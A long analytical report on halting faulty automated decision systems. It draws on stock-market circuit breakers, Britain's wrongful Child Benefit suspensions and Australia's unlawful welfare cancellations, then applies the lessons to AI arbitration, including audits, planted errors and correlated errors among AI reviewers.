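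The weakest part of the halt was its reliance on a phone call. CME, the main exchange for futures on the index, halted its market by hand after hearing the news on a conference line. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. A minute's delay would hardly matter in arbitration, but an operator whose staff must hold a meeting before halting the system could easily lose a week.

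The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. In 1988 they set them as fixed numbers of points, equal to falls of about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points came to mean a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, but that October they still halted trading when the market was down only 4.54%, a fall that had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. The market reopened, fell further and closed early. The exchanges then switched to 10%, 20% and 30%, but in the "flash crash" of May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without reaching the first threshold. The present thresholds are a compromise between the sensitive ones of 1997 and the looser ones that replaced them.

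An arbitration threshold can become outdated in the same way. Five errors in an audit of 50 cases is a reasonable limit for a model with a 3% error rate. If the operator replaces that model with one with a 0.3% error rate, the rate could rise tenfold and the audit would still almost never find five errors.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, with much tighter thresholds. A move of 5% in the index of the country's 300 largest listed companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the market reached both thresholds on the first day, with the fall growing from 5% to 7% within seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. According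 to the German broadcaster DW, it hit the second threshold that day one minute after trading resumed.

The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the circuit breaker had amplified the market's swings, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT (2016). BOFIT also points out that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. A simple test on old data would therefore have shown that the thresholds were too tight for the Chinese market.

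Even that test might have been too optimistic, because people behave differently when they know a halt is near. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a model that Chen and his colleagues built to explain it, some investors are optimistic and borrow money to buy shares, while others are pessimistic. A halt would stop the optimists from selling when bad news arrives, which makes it dangerous to hold shares with borrowed money, so they sell early as the price approaches the threshold. Their selling pushes the price down towards the pessimists' valuation and makes the halt more likely. Data from before the rule contain none of this selling, so a regulator that relies on them will underestimate how often the halt will occur.

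### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version, reports data that fit the model. According to Vereckey's summary, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers took trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market got closer, large falls became more likely, trading increased, and price swings grew at an increasing rate.

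This is good evidence that markets become more volatile near a threshold, but weaker evidence that the threshold causes this. The market only gets close to a 7% fall on terrible days, when prices might have swung wildly anyway.

The exchanges' report reaches the opposite conclusion. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. A strong magnet effect would have pushed it past both. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. But this evidence comes from a handful of days in one month, and the exchanges were assessing their own system.

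Both sides could be right if the strength of the effect depends on the threshold. A 7% move is far from a normal day's trading in New York, while a 5% move was not unusual in China in 2015. Hui Chen, a co-author, told Vereckey that regulators should base the threshold on how much a market normally moves, and that a tight one is likely to backfire.

South Korea is a more recent example of a market whose threshold no longer fits it. Its circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8%. Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026) counts 13 of these halts in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 16 in all the years before. The average daily swing had risen from 1% in 2025 to 2.88%, but the thresholds had not changed.

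Korea also has a smaller halt, called a sidecar, which stops only computerised program trading for five minutes while individual investors keep trading. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports 43 sidecars on the main index by the end of July. Critics say that orders pile up during the pause and flood in afterwards, and that halts this frequent have lost much of their effect. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar and triggered the full circuit breaker. But on 6 November the main index partly recovered after a halt, from 8.5% down when trading stopped to 6% down at the close, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tracks U.S. stocks to tank nearly 9% after opening* and International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. Nobody knows what would have happened on any of these days without the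 halt.

### What carries over to arbitration

The advice about thresholds applies well to arbitration. A threshold has to be clearly above normal variation, and the operator has to revise it when normal conditions change. Chen also advises regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly instead of relying on price alone. In arbitration, the share of claims that buyers win is like the price because it can change for good reasons, while errors found by audits are direct evidence of failure.

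American exchanges and their data services also test the circuit breaker four times a year, and the working group wanted the most important trading firms to take part at least once a year. An arbitration service could test its auditors by secretly giving them a week of awards from a model with a known fault and measuring how long they take to halt the model.

Markets and arbitration differ most clearly in how they should restart after a halt. An American market reopens after 15 minutes whatever has happened, because the pause is meant to give people time to think. A faulty model stays faulty until somebody repairs it, so a timer is the wrong restart condition for arbitration.

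The magnet effect should be weaker too, because parties to a dispute can't see how close the service is to a halt. An investor can watch the index fall towards 7%, but only the operator knows that the running score for late-delivery claims is at 1. If the operator published the score live, merchants who benefit from the fault would have a reason to rush their cases through before the halt. The operator could avoid this by publishing the rule in advance and the scores a month or two later.

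When one investor sells, the price falls for everyone, so panic can spread from one share to another. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that pausing a single share may not improve trading in that share but helps stop trouble spreading to others in a falling market. In arbitration, one wrong award doesn't cause another unless people can exploit the fault behind it, such as a failure to detect forged photographs. More people could then exploit that fault, so a quick halt on that type of claim prevents more errors than the current weekly total suggests.

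### Halts that a party provokes to delay payment

A halt in arbitration usually helps whoever has to pay, unlike a market halt, which stops buyers and sellers alike. A company about to lose a $90,000 dispute gains about $1,800 from a three-month delay if it would otherwise borrow at 8% a year. If the company is close to bankruptcy, the delay may be worth far more to it, and the winner may never be paid.

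How easily a party can trigger a halt depends on the signal used. Suppose the service stops late-delivery claims when appeals reach three times their normal level of 6.5 a week. A merchant that lost 30 such claims could trigger the halt alone by appealing all of them, which would cost $1,500 at $50 each. If the merchant owes $200 on each claim, this makes no sense, because delaying payment of the $6,000 total for a month is worth only about $40. But a company with a $90,000 award against it in the same category could decide that a halt is worth $1,500.

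A random audit is much harder to manipulate. Suppose a party files 20 of the week's 200 late-delivery claims, designs them to confuse the model, and the model gets them all wrong. The share of wrong decisions rises from 3% to about 13%, but the chance that three of the five audited cases are wrong is still under 2%. Quietly refunding the few people who appeal wouldn't hide a real fault from the auditors either.

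Complaints and appeals should therefore trigger an extra audit, and only the audit should trigger a halt. In the example, the auditors would check 20 late-delivery claims, find perhaps one error, and let the service continue, so the merchant would have spent $1,500 without causing any delay.

The operator can also make delay less profitable. If the loser owes interest for the time the case is halted, at or above the rate a bank would charge it, a solvent company gains nothing by waiting. Interest won't deter a company that can't borrow, so in those cases the money has to be in escrow before the dispute starts. That is normal on a marketplace but rare in construction.

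## What happened when governments halted automated decisions?

In two recent cases, governments halted a faulty process only after it had caused most of its harm. Britain's tax authority had suspended Child Benefit for about 14,400 eligible families before it stopped opening new cases in October 2025. Australia's employment department learned in September 2023 that it might be cancelling unemployment payments unlawfully, but kept cancelling them for almost ten months.

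People were involved in every case in both processes while the faults went on. In Britain, a data match flagged families who seemed to have moved abroad, and staff suspended each payment by hand. In Australia, an official decided whether a job seeker had a good excuse for missing an obligation, and software handled the remaining steps.

### The pilot that Britain didn't copy

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. To find families who had left, HMRC compared its records with Home Office travel data, which come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), these data include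 people who booked a flight but never took it. At first the matching used only flights, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry appeared to have left for good.

HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024. The Home Office flagged 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show wages from British employers, for signs that they were still working in Britain. This check removed 527 people, and simpler checks removed another 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It found 61% of them ineligible.

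Even with the employment check, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. It treated the high share of ineligible claims as a good reason to keep suspending payments before asking questions.

For the full rollout, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit. When they were delayed, it hired temporary staff, decided that the PAYE check was too difficult for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. People at a working-level workshop made that decision in May 2025. They also approved a longer letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to most European countries. A third, accidental change extended the Home Office data from the previous 12 months of absences to the previous five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. No single senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed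 the risks of the changes.

One fault in the travel data was already present in the pilot. People in Northern Ireland can fly out of a British airport, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, so the data show a departure but no return. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants whom HMRC investigated (90%) were eligible. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that a senior HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably covered only 140 Northern Irish cases, which might not have been enough to reveal the problem.

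That sample was probably large enough, though. About 65 of 140 flagged claimants would have been eligible at the pilot's overall rate, compared with about 126 at the rate later seen in Northern Ireland. The employment check may have hidden some of the difference, but a gap that large would show up in 140 cases if someone counted Northern Ireland separately.

### From the first calls to the halt

The rollout began slowly in August 2025 and sped up in mid-September. The National Audit Office's weekly figures show that warning signs increased as the caseload grew.

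| Week starting | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |
| 3 November | 0 | 2,803 | 19 |

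HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and complaints about Child Benefit checks in general didn't rise. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls mounted and the press and MPs took up the story. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month.

Two weeks is quick for a government department, but HMRC opened about 9,800 enquiries in the fortnight from 13 October, 41% of the total. If these cases were typical, about 6,000 of the families were eligible.

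The halt still prevented a good deal of harm. HMRC put off more than 14,000 matches it hadn't started on until it had changed the process. Assuming the same error rate, this spared more than 8,000 eligible families a suspension.

The halt did not by itself restore payments to the 23,794 families whose payments HMRC had already suspended, and they had to wait for staff to reach their cases. HMRC ran a simplified PAYE check on the open cases, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other families confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. By mid-November it had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible families, but more than 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children goes without about £360 during an eight-week suspension. HMRC later paid the arrears.

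The missing employment check, which most accounts blame, explains only part of the damage. The later check cleared 5,327 families, 37% of those found eligible. Even with the check, HMRC would probably have suspended payments to most of the other 9,000, because it suspended payments before making enquiries, as it had in the pilot.

Suspending payments first saved little money. Giving everyone a month's notice would have meant paying the ineligible families for about four more weeks, or roughly £1.5 million for 9,300 families with an average number of children. HMRC says the whole exercise protected £60 million. HMRC also wanted the suspensions to prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

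### The error figures were wrong too

HMRC's early figures made the checks look much worse than they were. The table compares those figures with the corrected ones in a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Ineligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | About 15,000 | 1,019 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
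| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| End of February 2026 | – | – | 13,700 | 9,600 |
| 27 July 2026 | – | – | 14,400 | 9,300 |

The first problem was bad record-keeping. HMRC had counted people it screened out without opening an enquiry, which inflated the number of eligible families by about 4,200, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter. The same review raised the number of Northern Irish cases from 346 to about 800, so HMRC had missed more than half of the group with the highest error rate.

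Even with correct records, the cases finished early would have given a misleading picture of the whole. Parents who live in Britain and need the money reply quickly, while those who have moved abroad often don't reply at all, and HMRC has to wait before closing their cases. At the end of December, 93% of finished cases had gone in the family's favour. By July, when HMRC had finished nearly all the cases, the share had fallen to 61%.

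HMRC's own forecast, by contrast, was too high. In the internal report that The Detail obtained, HMRC still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, close to the pilot's result. An observer in the winter of 2025–26 could therefore have believed that the checks were right 64% of the time or about 5% of the time, when the actual figure was 39%.

The 39% figure is uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who never answered. The number has fallen by about 300 since February as people asked HMRC to reconsider. But the National Audit Office thinks that letting people confirm their eligibility by phone probably made the check easier to pass.

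An arbitration service could make the same mistake if it measured its errors by completed appeals. Clear errors are quick to reverse and difficult cases take longer, so the reversal rate would start high and then fall, even if the model hadn't changed.

### Restarting at 50 cases a week

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with no more than 50 new enquiries a week, and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. It restored the employment check at the start, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Families now get a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision.

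A low limit contains the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it doesn't help anyone find the fault. The original rollout also started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in its first seven weeks, and HMRC learned too little from them to stop the expansion. The restart was different because a separate team checked how every case was handled and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters.

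By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, up from 39% in the first rollout. The final share may be higher if ineligible cases again take longer to close. At 100 enquiries a week since April, HMRC would have opened fewer than 2,000 by then, so it must have sped up considerably while knowing the results of only about one in six new cases.

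HMRC had forecast savings of £350 million over five years but now expects to save less. To make up some of the shortfall, it proposes to look further back for absences, as it did by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began.

### A law that changed while the software didn't

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for unemployed people who miss appointments, don't apply for enough jobs or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. After repeated failures, a person enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure in this zone costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

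Until April 2022, officials had to cancel the payment if they found that the person had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, they might decide against it if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

Nothing changed in practice, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). When an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the software immediately cancelled the person's payment. Officials didn't consider the new question, and the system gave them no opportunity to. This led to 985 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people.

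The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the policy, had meant the new wording to support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. In April 2021, Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the change from "must" to "may" and said that discussing it was critically important. The department replied that it didn't expect any process to change, and the Ombudsman found no sign that the agency pursued the matter further.

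Quality checks missed the fault because they used the wrong standard. The department tested its software against its own business rules, which the software followed correctly. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in law, but its staff wrongly believed that the automatic cancellations had one.

The people affected were unlikely to notice either. Each had missed an obligation and received the penalty they had been warned about. To challenge it on the right ground, they would have needed to know that an official should have considered a second question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the penalty letters didn't explain decisions well enough and that information on how to seek a review was unclear. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

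### Ten months between the warning and the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. A draft arrived in March 2024, and the department's secretary, its most senior official, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The department didn't need the final advice to stop, since that came in September.

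The Ombudsman isn't sure that the department should have paused cancellations at the first warning, but thinks it should have done so soon after the draft in March. That seems too generous to the department, because a pause would have cost little and waiting put the risk on people already living below the poverty line. The department cancelled an average of about 37 payments a month, and the compensation paid so far averages about A$1,445 a person, so letting everyone keep their payments for those ten months would have cost roughly A$500,000.

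The department's halt was also too narrow. It kept cancelling payments under a separate rule, for people whose payments it had suspended and who didn't get back in touch within four weeks. Another 45 people wrongly lost their payments under this rule before the secretary paused it too, on 24 September 2024. Around the same time, the department found that its software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong date, which gave people two days too few to respond.

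The number 45 greatly understates the importance of this second rule. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that there were more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause, under the rules that the department has since brought back. The rule paused in July had produced fewer than 500 a year.

The gap is harder to excuse for the smaller penalties. Parliament's change from "must" to "may" also applied when officials took away one or two weeks' payment, but the department didn't pause those reductions until 6 March 2025, eight months after the first pause. It had paused a third kind of cancellation, for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour, only the day before.

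The department made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations in July 2024. The Ombudsman heard about the problem in late November, and thinks the department should have reported it at the time of the pause. People who had lost payments therefore had no reason to come forward for almost five months.

### Restarting in stages

The department had previously fixed two faults in this system that had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but the fixes created another fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte finished a review of the software and could not give any assurance that its decisions were sound.

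The department therefore planned to bring the penalties back gradually. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the department's secretary, said it would resume cancelling payments to people who don't get back in touch, and suspending payments to people who refuse a suitable job, on 26 October 2026. The restart depended on successful software tests, better guidance for officials and additional safeguards. Duggan expected the remaining penalties, including the cancellations that the department paused first, to return in early 2027 with more human involvement.

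The first stage went ahead in late October, The Point reported in *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Welfare groups had objected that the department hadn't answered their questions about legality and might not be able to handle the extra calls. Unlike HMRC, the department didn't announce a weekly limit. If the old volume returned, a fault in the resumed cancellations could affect more than 1,500 people a week.

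The 2022 law also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, binding safeguards for digital employment services on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. The department drafted one, then postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman objected that the department could have adopted the framework and revised it later. Duggan planned to publish a draft for consultation in August 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework.

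### Who noticed, who could stop it and who got paid

| | Britain's Child Benefit checks | Australia's benefit cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Fault began | August 2025 | April 2022 |
| Who noticed | Claimants, then the press and MPs | Outside lawyers working on another issue |
| From warning to halt | About two weeks | Almost ten months |
| Who stopped it | HMRC | The department's secretary |
| What continued | Suspensions already in place | Some other cancellations until September 2024, the rest and the reductions until March 2025 |
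| Restart | March 2026, at 50 cases a week | From October 2026, in stages |

The British fault was much easier to notice. Thousands of families lost money within a few weeks, knew they hadn't moved abroad and phoned the same organisation. The Australian fault affected about eight people a week, and each penalty looked like the normal result of breaking a rule.

In both countries, the organisation running the process was the only one that stopped it. The British board that had approved the data sharing didn't oversee how HMRC used the matches, and HMRC had no duty to tell it about the dropped check. The National Audit Office and the Ombudsman published their findings long after the halts. MPs and journalists put pressure on HMRC while the fault was still causing harm, but the customers of a private arbitration service can't count on similar pressure, especially if their awards are confidential.

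HMRC's repayments were simpler because it knew exactly what it owed. It restored eligible families' payments and backdated them. Compensation for distress or other losses was much rarer. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It presented the low figure as a sign that there were few serious problems, but it might also mean that few people knew they could ask for compensation or thought it worth the effort.

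In Australia, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of about A$873,000 by December 2025. The average is close to four weeks of the basic payment, so it probably covered little beyond the lost benefit. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the department had caused. The department has since promised a new round of compensation and will invite people to apply.

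Some of the 964 people whose payments were cancelled might have lost them even if an official had considered the question properly. A cancellation can still be unlawful because nobody exercised the required judgement. Repayment is difficult because the department has to work out, years later, what an official would have decided. An arbitration service would have the same difficulty with awards that its arbitrators signed without reading the file.

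### Why no threshold triggered either halt

HMRC tracked calls, savings and the share of ineligible claims, but it hadn't decided which of these figures would lead it to stop the checks. It knew the checks would catch some eligible families, and had described the effect on them as a small administrative burden, but it never set a limit on how many it would accept.

The call figures could have served as a rough trigger for a halt. A rule that stopped new enquiries at 12 calls per 100 open cases would have halted the rollout after the week of 29 September, before HMRC opened about 14,600 of the enquiries. But a limit of 12 is easy to choose in hindsight. The ratio had already reached 10 in mid-August, when there were fewer than 900 open cases, and a new letter or a busy news week could also push it up.

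A limit based on finished cases would have been worse. Eligible families finish first, so the early results would have looked bad even if HMRC had followed the pilot exactly.

A small audit would have avoided both problems. HMRC didn't have enough experienced staff to run the employment check on every match, but a few of them could have run it on 100 randomly chosen families whose payments had been suspended. The later check cleared 22% of the families in the rollout, so the audit would have found about 22 who were apparently still working in Britain. HMRC could have done this in August, when it had suspended only a few hundred payments, without waiting for families to reply to letters.

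No error-rate threshold would have worked in Australia. When the law changed on 8 April 2022, every one of these cancellations became unlawful, but the software kept working as before, so the number of cancellations, the reasons for them and the results of the usual checks gave no sign of a fault. The department would have needed a halt triggered by the new law itself, stopping cancellations that day until somebody had compared the software with the new wording.

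Arbitration services will face the same problem whenever a marketplace changes its refund terms or a legislature amends consumer law. If a model keeps applying the old rule, its decisions will be consistent with its earlier ones, and an auditor who hasn't read the new rule will see no error.

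## What makes review and halts more reliable?

Human review probably works better when people read fewer files and decide each one properly. A second AI model can pick the files, even though it makes many of the same mistakes as the first. Most of the evidence for this and other design changes comes from fields other than adjudication. In the strongest study of adjudication itself, lawyers checked a random sample of a US board's draft decisions for nearly 15 years, and the checks made no measurable difference.

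### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from American veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits, usually disability compensation. It randomly chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions. Veterans appealed both kinds about equally often, and the court above the Board overturned both about equally often.

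The researchers think the programme failed because it had two conflicting purposes. The lawyers were supposed to correct errors, but every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho works, the Board reported 91–95% accuracy for over a decade by counting errors very leniently. But when the lawyers found no error and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back almost three-quarters of the time. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, said its talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

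The three-quarters figure, like the reversal rates in health insurance, is not an error rate, and the court often objects to the explanation rather than the result. The comparison between the two random groups doesn't have this problem, but its reviewers rarely objected to anything. If the lawyers found errors in only 5–9% of drafts, even perfect corrections would have left more than 90% unchanged.

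Some of these weaknesses remained after the study. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors and could send a memo only if most of them and their chief agreed. The judge could then ignore the memo, and the Board didn't track whether anyone corrected the error. The Board had also lost the data behind two of the four annual accuracy rates that GAO asked about. It has since said that judges must reply to each memo in writing, but GAO lists all four of its recommendations as open.

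An arbitration service that advertises its accuracy would have the same conflict of interest. It could reduce the conflict by having one group correct drafts and another group, paid by someone else, measure the error rate. This second group should count every case they would have decided differently, not only the indisputable mistakes.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, should cover how courts keep decisions accurate across many cases, as well as the opportunities they give each litigant. Marcus also worked on the veterans study. Their argument is about public courts, so it wouldn't apply directly to a private service, but it suggests a duty to measure errors, which current laws on AI decisions lack.

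### Better conditions for reviewers

Reviewers who decide before they see the machine's answer are less likely to adopt its mistakes, as the mock criminal cases in Spain showed. But deciding all 2,000 weekly disputes from scratch would take about 50 people, so an operator can afford to do this for only some of them.

Reviewers most need evidence that the machine lacked when the file itself is misleading. In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, state auditors interview households again and collect new information, so they can discover income from an unreported job that an AI reading only the file can't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the use of AI flags in 26 states and Washington, D.C., all of which had error rates high enough for a federal penalty. With flags from an AI that saw only the file, 19 of the 27 got below the penalty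 threshold, and all 27 did when the AI could also detect what applicants had left out. These results depend on assumptions about what an AI would notice, but they show how much a file-only check could miss.

In a refund dispute, the equivalent might be a five-minute video call in which the buyer shows the cracked phone, since a call is harder to fake than a photograph, at least for now.

The evidence for protecting reviewers' time is weaker. The veterans board's 90 or so judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, or more than 500 each. The total later rose to 85,000, and the board still reported 94% accuracy. About 100 of its staff lawyers complained to Congress in 2017 that higher quotas, bad management and poor training had led to inaccurate decisions. They were in a position to know, but nobody measured how many of the errors came from the quotas. A minimum time per file wouldn't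 guarantee attention. Paying arbitrators by the hour instead of a flat fee seems more promising, because they would be paid for the time it takes to read another exhibit.

### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. An arbitration service could similarly give a reviewer a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as ignoring an amendment to the contract, and reveal the mistake afterwards.

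Planting errors is mainly useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, because the operator already knows the right answers. If the service plants 20 a week among its 2,000 files, this takes 10 hours of review. After ten weeks, the operator can estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about six or seven percentage points.

Planting 20 errors does little to keep reviewers alert, because it raises the share of wrong drafts only from 3% to about 4%. To reach 10%, the service would have to plant about 156 errors a week, which would take 78 hours. The laboratory searches described earlier suggest that this might help but would also cause more false alarms. There seems to be no published trial with arbitrators.

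Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the person who plants them has to think of them first. An operator can make them more realistic by reusing mistakes found in its own audits. It also needs a reliable way to stop drafts with planted errors from reaching the parties.

### Random selection or the model's own confidence?

If people can't read every file, they can review the ones where the model's confidence is lowest. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how well this might work in public services. Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The model ran with eight slightly different set-ups, which agreed with human coders 68–70% of the time. Yorke marked an answer for human review if the model's confidence score for it was below 0.99.

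Across the eight set-ups, this rule selected between 0.9% and 41% of the answers. In the standard set-up, it selected 36%. Accuracy was 83.6% among the rest, compared with 69.6% overall, so the selected answers contained about two-thirds of the errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule selected only 0.9% of the answers and missed nearly all the errors. This may be partly because the software could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. But a company could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would notice only that they had less work.

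Sending people only the cases where the set-ups gave different answers would also have missed many errors. All eight gave the same answer to 908 questions, and 191 of those answers differed from the human coders' answers. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and Yorke didn't test what reviewers would have done with any of the cases.

The food-assistance simulation compares two ways to choose cases. A statistical risk score estimates how likely a case is to contain an error. An AI flag identifies a specific problem, such as a payslip that doesn't match the recorded wage. Chohlas-Wood found that in the typical state, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

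That ratio depends heavily on assumed correction rates. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real, that checking one takes five minutes, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Each corrected error therefore takes about eight minutes. Without a flag, staff spend ten minutes on each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting an error there. If one part in ten contains an error, each corrected error takes 200 minutes. Combined review remained more efficient in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but the simulation did not test AI on real files or reviewers on real flags.

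Selecting files by confidence is useful for correcting errors but unsuitable for measuring them. A model with the late-delivery fault may assign full confidence to its wrong decisions, in which case none of them would reach a person. Only a random sample gives every wrong award a chance of being found, so the blind audit has to stay random however the operator selects files for correction.

### Can a second AI model do the reviewing?

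A second model costs far less than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired, but its mistakes aren't independent of the first model's. If they were, it would catch nearly all of the first model's errors.

The legal evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The panel included some weak models, which put voting at a disadvantage in that comparison. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas an arbitration model can consult the contract.

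*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger collection of models. On one set of general-knowledge questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had made them, so the problem may grow as models improve.

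One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, calculated that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 votes, though the panel still beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

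Two recent experiments tested models as reviewers and gave conflicting results on whether the reviewer should come from a different model family. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave small open models 300 claims along with the evidence, which is closer to arbitration than testing what the models remember. One model checked the findings that others proposed. Using a checker from a different family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of the original judge. The checking stage still helped, but asking the same small model five times and taking the majority verdict helped just as much.

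In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 software-related texts. Two reviews by the model that had written the texts found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song, who worked alone, had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

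A strong model's mistakes are also harder for a reviewing model to catch than a weaker model's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models contradict themselves in ways that are easy to spot, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern in advanced mathematics.

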